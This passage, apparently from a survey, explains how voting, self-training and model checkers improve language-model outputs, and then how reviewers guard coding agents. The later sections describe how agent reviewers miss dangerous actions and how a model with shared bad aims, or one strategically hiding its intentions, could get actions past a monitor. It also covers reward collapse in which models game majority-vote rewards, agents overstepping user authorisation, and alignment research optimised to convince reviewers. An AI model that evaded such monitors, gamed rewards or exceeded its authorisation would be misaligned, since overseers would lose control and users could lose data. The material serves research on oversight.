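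The chance that this picks the right answer has a simple formula. Suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree, which is the worst case. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k ahead and contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and has probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k).

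The original sequence is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever n is. Every sequence that ends in the right answer has such a mirror image, so that factor is also the overall odds of a right decision:

chance of a right step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 99%, the odds that a single reply is correct are 99 to 1, and each vote added to the lead multiplies those odds by 99. The next table applies this to a task of 1,048,575 steps.

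| Lead required (k) | Odds that a step is right | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 98.9% | 4.1 |

With k = 3, the system makes about one error per 970,000 steps, so a little over a million steps would produce 1.08 errors on average. The chance of no errors is e^(−1.08), or 34%. One more vote per step makes success almost certain. For a billion steps, k = 5 would be enough for a 90% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method looks promising in theory.

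Two things limit it. The formula works only if p is above one half. At exactly one half, voting is a coin toss, and below that a larger lead makes the wrong answer more certain to win. (If wrong replies disagree with one another, the right answer needs only to be more common than any single wrong one.)

The other limit is on how many steps each vote can cover. Meyerson and colleagues show that if each reply covers m steps instead of one, the cost rises by a factor of roughly 1/p^(m−1), because complete replies rarely match. With p at 99%, the task is 2.7 times as expensive with replies of 100 steps, and about 23,000 times as expensive with replies of 1,000 steps. MAKER therefore uses one step per reply.

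### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that wrote out all the moves in one go did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then fell to zero.

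The generator was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length. Each request contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next request. The requests included no earlier history.

The researchers estimated the error rate from a sample of steps and calculated that a lead of three votes (k = 3) should give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. This is higher than the 34% in the table because the model was right more than 99% of the time. With one error per 1,000 replies, the same lead gives a 99.9% chance.

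MAKER also discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so they barely affected the average error rate, but they mattered because they clustered on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The number was much higher when the researchers kept long replies and used a program to repair bad formatting, and it fell when they discarded both kinds of reply.

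The run finished with every move correct. Nearly all the steps needed only the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds. A simpler rule, accepting the first answer to get three votes, would also have produced a perfect run.

This is strong evidence that voting can remove random slips on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence about checking. No request asked a model whether a move was good, and the system selected moves by agreement alone. Each prompt also supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Meyerson and colleagues designed the prompts this way to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one, and they point out that a short program can solve the puzzle too.

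Like voting on whole answers, voting on steps requires answers that match. In the Towers of Hanoi, the strategy allows only one right move at each point, so all right replies are identical, but the proposals for freeing disk space would not match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could identify which replies are equivalent, but this reintroduces a checker that can make errors.

### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

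The calculation for MAKER assumes that every step has the same error rate. That was nearly true for the Towers of Hanoi. Pushkin and Abbe (2026) report in *LEAD* that the reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate below 8% on every step of that puzzle with up to 12 disks. They found a very different pattern in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping.

In this puzzle, n red and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them. A piece can slide into the empty space or jump into it over one piece of the other colour. The goal is to swap the two colours, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. As before, the prompt supplied a strategy, and the model had to give each move and the resulting position.

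Most steps had an error rate near zero. But from n = 12 upwards, o4-mini got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time, and GPT-5.2 had similar trouble at n = 15. The error was usually in writing out the new position. When a move added a piece to a long row of identical ones, the model wrote one too few or one too many. It tended to make the same mistake each time.

A single step like this is enough to make voting fail. Suppose that the model always gets 194 of the 195 steps right, but gives the same wrong answer to the remaining one 60% of the time. Taking one reply per step completes the puzzle 40% of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers that to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. Yet the average error rate is only 0.3%, and at that rate the formula with k = 3 would predict almost certain success. A trial that measures only the average, as MAKER's did, therefore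 cannot detect this problem.

The results matched that reasoning. Working one step at a time, o4-mini could not get past n = 11 however many votes it took. Pushkin and Abbe still found that one step per request was far better than letting the model write many steps at once, even when the model started afresh from the current position each time. Extra text in the prompt made results worse. For example, asking a model to solve a tiny version of the puzzle first made it do worse on the real one.

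The drawback of working in isolation is that once the software has accepted a wrong position, the next request starts from that position and contains no sign of the error.

### Looking several moves ahead

Pushkin and Abbe's remedy, which they call LEAD, asks the model for a run of eight moves on the steps where its answers disagree. For each step, it works as follows:

1. The model gives several independent answers for the next step. If they all agree, the software accepts that answer.
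2. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves starting from the current position, and eight more from each of the one or two positions before it.
3. The software discards any run that contradicts the moves already made, and asks for another.
4. Each remaining run counts as one vote for whatever it gives as the step in question. This repeats until one answer leads by three votes.

Looking ahead can help the model catch a mistake and correct it in the same reply, since a position with a missing piece may lead to moves that make no sense. But starting earlier seems to matter more. On the hardest step for GPT-5.2 at n = 15, runs that began at that step got it right 50% of the time. Runs that began one move earlier got it right 74% of the time, and runs that began two or three moves earlier always did. The mistake seems to depend on the exact position in the prompt, so reaching the same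 step from a different starting position can avoid it.

Tests with parts of the method removed support the same conclusion. The table shows how often each version solved the whole puzzle when runs could start from three positions.

| Version | o4-mini, n = 13 | GPT-5.2, n = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 100% |
| Without looking past the current step | 24% | 100% |
| Without discarding contradictory runs | 80% | 92% |
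| Without the earlier starting points | 0% | 60% |
| One step per request, with voting | 0% | 0% |

Looking ahead from the hard step alone did not help o4-mini, but it did help GPT-5.2. The combination worked best for both. Difficulty depends on which awkward steps a puzzle contains. It did not simply increase with length, since o4-mini solved the puzzle only 56% of the time at n = 12.

LEAD is a way of asking a different question, like the leap-year check that used weekdays instead of the leap-year rule. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, or roughly 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million per solution with plain voting and 460,000 with one reply per step.

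The method can also miss the steps where it is most needed, because it looks ahead only when the first answers disagree. If a model makes the same mistake 95% of the time, 17 answers will all contain it 42% of the time, and the software will accept them. Pushkin and Abbe had this problem with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and with Qwen3-235B-Thinking at n = 16. To deal with it, they compared 70 answers per step instead of the usual n, which would lower the chance of a unanimous mistake to 3% at the same error rate.

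Much of the difficulty in Checkers Jumping came from making the model keep track of the board. A few lines of code could have applied each move and returned the new position, but Pushkin and Abbe left such tools out to study the model by itself. Agents working on a real computer usually have this help, because the computer runs each command and returns the result. Their hard steps are more likely to be decisions about what to do next, which neither puzzle tests because both prompts supplied the strategy.

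## Training a model on its own selections

A selection loop has to generate and judge new candidates for every task, because the model itself never changes. A developer can also use the selected outputs as training data, so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones on its first attempt. One round of this has four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each of a set of questions.
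2. The checker, which may be the same model, judges every answer.
3. Software discards the answers with low scores.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the answers that remain.

In the example that introduced the generation-verification gap, filtering raised a model's accuracy from 25% to 50%. If the model learned to reproduce the filtered answers exactly, it would be right 50% of the time with a single draw and no checker. Training is never exact, so Song and colleagues allow for an error ε, the most by which the new model's accuracy can differ from that of the filtered answers:

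improvement in single-draw accuracy ≥ gap − ε

This follows from the definitions. The filtered answers are more accurate than the old model's by the gap, and the new model's accuracy is at most ε below theirs. With a gap of 25 points and an ε of 3 points, accuracy rises from 25% to at least 47%.

### Why the gains stop

The bound covers one round, and whether a second round helps depends on the kind of mistakes the checker makes. The checker in the example accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, so the odds that an answer is right triple once it is accepted. If the checker's mistakes were random each time, three rounds would raise accuracy from 25% to 50%, then 75%, then 90%.

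But if the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a second round leaves accuracy at 50%, because the only wrong answers left after the first round are ones that the checker accepts. The model has also stopped producing the right answers that the checker rejected, so even a better checker could not select them later.

Song and colleagues repeated the process with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. On the harder MATH problems, this took four rounds. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap because they also learned to write their answers in the format the grading software required.

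Training also changed coverage. With a few samples per question, the model was more likely than before to produce at least one right answer, but with many samples it was less likely. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognise some rare right answers, so training teaches it to stop giving them and reinforces the wrong answers it accepts.

They tested this by replacing the checker while training the 7-billion-parameter model. Coverage did not fall when they filtered with the true answers. It fell again when the 72-billion-parameter model did the checking, because that model also accepted some wrong answers and the smaller model converged on them.

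### Better with a few attempts, worse with many

A perfect filter does not always preserve coverage, though. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write small programs that transform text, such as names or dates. The model saw two examples of what a program should do. An exact interpreter then ran each of the model's programs on those examples and on others the model had not seen. Only programs that passed every example became training data for the next round.

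The table shows how often at least one attempt was right, before and after two rounds.

| Tasks | Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Strozzi calls this amplification, meaning that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find but did not let it solve more tasks overall. The gains did not compound, which would have required each round to gain more than the last or the trained model to solve tasks the original could not. Over four separate training runs, the first round added an average of 7.2 points on the easier tasks and the second added 1.9. On the harder tasks, they added 5.1 and 2.8. With 64 attempts, the original model did better than the trained one in all four runs.

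This differs from what Song and colleagues found when they filtered with true answers, so a faulty checker cannot be the only cause of lost coverage. Another likely cause is that even a perfect filter gives the model far more examples of what it already does well. If the model solves one kind of task half the time and another 1% of the time, 100 attempts at each yield about 50 correct examples of the first and one of the second.

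The training also reduced how much selection could improve accuracy afterwards. Strozzi used a separately trained checker to choose among programs that passed the visible examples, which raised accuracy by 9.1 points over a simple choice. All of that gain came from tasks where those programs behaved differently on new inputs, and such tasks became less common as training went on.

The experiment covers only two rounds, one small model and one artificial programming language. An exact filter can reward only programs the model has already found, and the method did nothing to encourage the model to look for unusual ones. Strozzi cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which much longer training on more varied tasks did let a model solve problems the original had never solved. Such results need careful interpretation, because a model that fails five times may succeed on the hundredth attempt.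 Several types of task with no successes in Strozzi's small samples proved solvable in a larger sample.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Self-training can also use majority voting instead of a checker. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a numerical reward and makes high-reward answers more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not it was correct.

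At best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems that were not in the training set. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training with the true answers. With the third, a large and difficult set called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. Longer training on one of the other sets eventually caused a collapse too.

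After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because 32 identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained this way on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received full reward for both answers.

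Even without a collapse, this kind of training rarely replaces a wrong answer that is already the most common. *SIMIT* (2026) proves this for an idealised case in which each update is exact. If the most common answer starts with a lead of δ in probability over every other, the chance that another answer overtakes it is at most

T × (K − 1) × e^(−Nδ²/2)

where T is the number of rounds, K the number of possible answers and N the number of votes per round. Suppose that a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and each of four other answers 10% of the time. With 64 votes per round, the chance that the wrong answer loses its lead within ten rounds is at most 1.3%.

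The proof does not cover cases where training on one question changes the answers to others, as it does in a real model. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a test in which a small Qwen model, trained on 64 multiple-choice questions, ended up choosing the same letter for most of them. Adding a reward for exploration could prevent this. But in some runs, a reward large enough to keep a model with varied answers from collapsing was too small to restore variety in one that had already collapsed.

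Shafayat and colleagues found simpler ways to avoid the problem. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training. Taking the majority answers from the original model once and keeping them fixed also made training stable and worked about as well. Training only on the third of the DAPO problems where the model's answers agreed most prevented a collapse for three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with true answers.

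### Using a model's comparisons to improve its writing

Stories have no final answer to count, so a vote cannot provide the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) first tested whether a model could pick out the better of its own stories. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair, and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, used as the judge of quality, preferred the chosen stories to ordinary ones. This preference was stronger when there were more candidates, and stronger for the larger Qwen3 model.

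They then used such comparisons as a reward. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared every pair on one criterion, such as whether the plot was coherent. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a new criterion. It counted for half the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half.

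They added criteria gradually because the model learned to exploit any fixed target. When they trained on one criterion alone, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The next table shows the separate effects of using comparisons and adding criteria gradually. FictionBench is a set of story prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and HealthBench tests answers to health questions.

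| Reward | Criteria | FictionBench wins over original | HealthBench improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | All at once | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Comparisons | All at once | 69.6% | – |
| Scores | Added gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Comparisons | Added gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons accounted for most of the benefit on stories, while adding the criteria gradually mattered more on health questions. Motwani and colleagues explain that many health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easy to score directly.

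The method needs no human ratings of individual stories, but people still supply the criteria. For the health questions, the researchers derived 13 general criteria from the benchmark's marking guides, which may have made that test easier. The measured improvement in the stories also varied by judge. On another set of writing prompts, Claude 4.5 Opus picked the trained model's stories 59.2% of the time but gave them a slightly lower average score than the original model's (40.0 against 40.8).

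Motwani and colleagues also prove a formula for the gain from choosing between two candidates:

gap = (average difference in quality) × (judge's skill above chance)

The judge's skill here is its probability of picking the better candidate, minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories differ by 10 points on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, its choice scores 10 × 0.2 = 2 points higher on average than a random pick. For small training steps, the model's improvement is proportional to this gain.

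Repeated training can make the candidates too similar in quality for selection to help, or leave the judge unable to tell which is better. The judge's skill can even become negative if the model learns to write worse stories that appeal to the judge. Further training then lowers quality.

### Training the checking skill

A developer can also directly train a model's ability to judge solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with ordinary training on mathematics. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps. One version earned rewards for solving problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. An answer key determined what was correct in both cases, so neither version's training relied on its own verdicts being right.

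The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for the judging version, so that it could not do well by always giving the same verdict. They also left out problems on which every attempt had failed. They then tested how accurately each version judged solutions written by another model.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
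| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge solutions, but their results support this only for the two smaller models. The largest model judged solutions almost as well after learning to solve problems as it did after learning to judge.

However, learning to judge helped the models solve problems. The next table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. It includes a version that alternated between the two kinds of training.

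| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

The models trained only to judge were about as accurate as those trained to solve, and their solutions were shorter. The 7B model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve, but on AIME 2025, one of the hardest sets, it scored 11.7% against 18.1%.

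One possible reason for the overall result is that a model trained to recognise errors can correct them while it works. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions, and the 7B models continued from there. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes more often than the one trained to solve.

Training the model to judge also made selection more effective. Each version of the 1.5B model wrote 32 answers per problem and judged them. For the version trained to judge, combining these verdicts with a majority vote beat the majority vote alone on three of four problem sets, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, and tied on the fourth. The largest gain was one extra problem out of 30. For the version trained to solve, adding verdicts changed the result by between −2.2 and +0.2 points.

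All these models are small, and the experiments cover only mathematics. The joint training in Singh and colleagues' *V1* had a similar benefit for programming, so the effect may not be limited to mathematics.

### Imitating good answers or learning from verdicts

Song and colleagues kept the answers that passed a filter and trained the model to imitate them, as did Strozzi. This method ignores the rejected answers and treats all the accepted ones as equally good. Reinforcement learning can use the verdicts on every answer. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions learning from verdicts is better than imitation, and that its advantage grows with the length of the solutions.

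Their theorem compares two ways of training the same model. In imitation, the model learns from n correct solutions written by an expert. In the other, the model writes n attempts of its own and receives the true reward for each. A checker is trained on these rewards, and the model is then trained to write solutions that the checker scores highly. Each solution can use up to H tokens, and its reward is higher the sooner it reaches the right answer.

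In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best expert by at least about H/√n, while learning from verdicts falls short by at most about H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 and 1, ignoring constants. When n grows in proportion to H, the difference between them grows as √H.

The result assumes that the model's solutions to a problem vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer. This variation makes an expert hard to imitate, because the examples do not show which of the expert's choices were useful. The model must also have a reasonable chance of producing an attempt clearly better than its own average, so that there are good attempts to identify. Finally, there must be enough data for the length of the solutions, and the expert's solutions must resemble ones the model could write itself.

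Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial puzzle in which a small model had to produce a hidden sequence. Learning from verdicts usually worked better than imitation, but imitation did better when the model's solutions varied little, mainly because the trained checker was less accurate then.

The theorem assumes that the original verdicts are true, so it does not apply to a model that learns from its own judgements. It does not require judging to be easier than generating.

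## Self-review as a safeguard, and the dispute over evaluation in AI oversight

So far, checkers have mostly served to pick better answers or supply training data, but a checker can also stop an agent from doing harm. Someone then has to decide what the checker reviews, what happens when it flags a problem, and when a person steps in.

### Reviewing a plan before carrying it out

In 2023, Seth Herd described an early version of this safeguard in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*. It was meant for agents such as AutoGPT, in which software repeatedly prompts a language model to plan and act towards a goal. In Herd's version, before the agent carries out a plan, the software sends the plan and the agent's goals for review to a new instance of the model that hasn't seen the earlier conversation. The goals include safety goals, such as checking with the user before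 doing anything dangerous or expensive.

The simplest review asks how likely the plan is to achieve those goals. Herd also sketches a longer one:

1. New instances list ways in which the plan could fail, and its worst side effects.
2. Other instances estimate how likely each of these is, and software averages their estimates.
3. If an outcome is too severe and too likely, the software asks the model for a different plan or asks a human.

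The agent with the full disk should list losing the customer database as a possible result of "delete the largest directory", and it should estimate a probability high enough to stop the plan.

Herd expects such a review to catch accidentally harmful plans, and plans that a model writes after slipping into the role of a fictional villain, since a new instance has not taken part in the conversation that led to that role. Developers also have a selfish reason to include the review, because the same questions reveal whether a plan will work.

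Herd does not consider the review reliable enough on its own. The reviewer has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the plan, and both may interpret a goal differently from the person who set it. Developers will also be tempted to weaken a review that is slow or rejects too many plans. The proposal uses verdicts only to block actions. If a developer also trained the agent on them, the agent could learn to write plans that merely appeal to the reviewer.

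### Careless steps and shared aims

A careless step, such as deleting the largest directory, is one the model would reject if asked about it directly. Catching such steps relies on judging being easier than generating, as best-of-N does, so measurements of best-of-N are some guide to how well review will work here.

Review may not stop a step that follows from an aim or false belief shared by the proposing and reviewing instances. Suppose training has rewarded a model so heavily for finishing tasks that it gives safety checks little weight. When a software release fails a check, the proposing instance retries with an option that skips the check. The reviewing instance can describe the command accurately and still approve it, because it gives the check just as little weight. A shared false belief has the same effect, as with the leap-year rule.

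Low error rates on mathematics do not measure this risk. On a mathematics problem, an answer key defines the errors, and a wrong answer gets through because the checker missed something. A reviewer with bad aims may notice everything and still approve the step, so greater skill at finding errors would not help. To measure the risk, researchers would need examples of steps that follow from bad aims, and these are hard to collect from a model that behaves well in tests.

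Developers of such reviewers make a similar distinction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions: an agent doing more than the user wanted, an honest mistake, instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its reviewer for overeager agents and honest mistakes, and reported that it was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice at the time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) warns that its reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act where the reviewer does not check.

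### Reviewers in deployed agents

Claude Code and Codex are agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that write software and run commands. Both can ask the user to approve risky actions, but people stop reading such requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one request per session was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. After 50 or more requests in a session, testers rejected about 5%. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

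In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. A model reviews every other action in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at length about any action it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it towards approval. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

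Codex carries out most actions in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access, and a second agent reviews requests to go outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this reviewer usually receives the first agent's messages to the user and the results of its actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review and the reviewer rejected seven. The first agent found a safer alternative to four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Claude Code calls in a human after three rejections in a row or 20 in one session.

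The two companies report fairly low error rates, but outside researchers found much higher ones on requests that leave unclear what the agent may act on. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 such requests for jobs like deleting old files or restarting services. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same requests to three products, including Qwen Code, a similar agent from the Qwen team.

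| Test | Product | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by its employees' agents | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, invented attempts to leak data | Claude Code | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, commands shown to the paid testers | Claude Code | 11% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues, invented overeager actions | Codex | 9.7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, unclear requests | Claude Code | 70% | 32% |
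| Yang and colleagues, unclear requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, unclear requests | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, unclear requests | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

The 17% in the first row comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

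Ji and colleagues' 70% miss rate covers only the actions that reached the reviewer. Over a third of the agent's changes were file edits inside the project, which skip review. Counting those edits raises the miss rate to 81%.

#### What the reviewer was missing

Yang and colleagues traced most of the misses to a lack of information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only that user's own files, but the request did not include this limit. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

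The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose items the agent could change, and where. When the products judged the same actions again, Claude Code missed 8% instead of 67%, Qwen Code missed 20% instead of 80%, and Codex missed 20% to 26% instead of 92%. The starting rates differ from the table because repeated verdicts vary. All three also blocked fewer acceptable actions. Using a stronger model as the reviewer, without the extra sentence, did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Most of these errors therefore came from missing information rather than carelessness or a bad aim. Asking the user could have fixed them, but reviewing the same information again could not.

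Some errors remained even with clear rules. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and it approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. When the agents themselves had the rules from the start, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 tasks.

A reviewer may also not know what a command will do. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, and in a badly written project it could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated container without network access before deciding whether to allow it. The reviewer receives a short report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper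 restores the container to its earlier state.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on tasks where an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred on 7.8% of these tasks with Caper, and on 35% to 94% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Caper works only for effects that software can undo, so it is better suited to running a build script than to sending an email or making a payment.

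### Supervising research done by AI

Most people can see why deleting a customer database is a bad idea. Research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is much harder to judge. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, argues that people can still supervise AI systems doing this research because evaluating work is easier than producing it.

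In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a large program written by a model. A person reading the whole program would miss many bugs, but if a second model points to a possible bug, the person can much more easily decide whether it is real. Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment* builds a strategy on this idea. Researchers could build a system that helps them find better alignment methods, instead of solving alignment once and for all. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years, according to the 2023 AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

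#### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

Leike and colleagues at OpenAI had already tested this kind of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's criticism was that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When a human had written a summary to mislead, people who saw the criticisms found the planted flaw 50% more often.

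For a person to benefit, though, the model has to state the flaw as well as detect it. Saunders and colleagues compared these abilities by using each to choose between two answers. First, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. Second, the model criticised both answers, humans judged how serious each valid criticism was, and the researchers took the answer with the less serious criticism. If the model's ratings lead to better choices than its criticisms do, it may be detecting flaws that it does not describe.

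On summaries, the ratings led to better choices than the criticisms did, by about the same margin for small and large models. The same was true of a type of logic puzzle, but the criticisms worked better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express. They also noted a less worrying explanation, that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary has a flaw without having identified it.

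Later work trained models to criticise more usefully. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that models' comments on mathematical solutions were often brief and mostly repeated the solution's own reasoning. To fix this, it had a model criticise each step, then criticise its own criticism, and trained on the combined result. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a model in two stages. In one example, the model could detect an error after the first stage, but its advice led to another wrong answer until the second stage, after which it led to the right one.

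OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code, and uses it on every code change proposed inside the company. The developers accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. The reviewer is close to the help Leike described, but its use does not show whether the model detects flaws that it fails to report.

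#### When the work is optimised to convince

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* that evaluation is not easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main problem. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. An AI system rewarded in training for research that convinces its reviewers may learn to write research that is convincing but wrong.

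An invented example shows how even a good reviewer can fail. Suppose one in a million of a system's proposals would work, and a reviewer accepts every good proposal and one in a thousand bad ones. The reviewer judges 99.9% of proposals correctly and might never have thought of the good one. Yet out of a million proposals, it would accept one good one and about a thousand bad ones. Evaluation is far easier than generation here, but still not reliable enough. Training the system to convince the reviewer would make the ratio worse.

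Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that it was unclear how serious this problem is for alignment research. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is often much easier than producing it, even without a formal statement of the problem, but it may be hardly easier in fields that depend on complicated judgements. Christiano placed alignment somewhere in between.

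Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy in those sciences because they have precise, robust concepts, which alignment does not have yet. Christiano responded that good concepts are also easier to recognise than to invent.

Both sides have also cited cryptography. People have often trusted ciphers that had hidden weaknesses. Cryptographers probably spent far more effort learning which attacks a cipher must resist than designing the widely used cipher AES, and they still cannot prove that AES is secure. On the other hand, recognising an attack is easier than discovering one.

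In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggested that his wider disagreement with Christiano comes from Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. Some readers objected that this confuses checking being easy with checking being easier than doing the work. They argued that delegation requires only the second, which can be true even when checking is difficult. But the invented example above shows that easier checking is not always enough, because the reviewer's errors also have to be rare compared with good proposals.

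A narrower form of the objection requires only one property that is essential for safety and too hard to check, such as whether a system is deceiving its developers. Relying on that system would be unsafe even if developers could check everything else. One reply is that some forms of deception are detectable, and finding them would warn developers that their training method produces deceptive systems, so they could stop using it. This helps only if developers find a detectable case first and are willing to stop.

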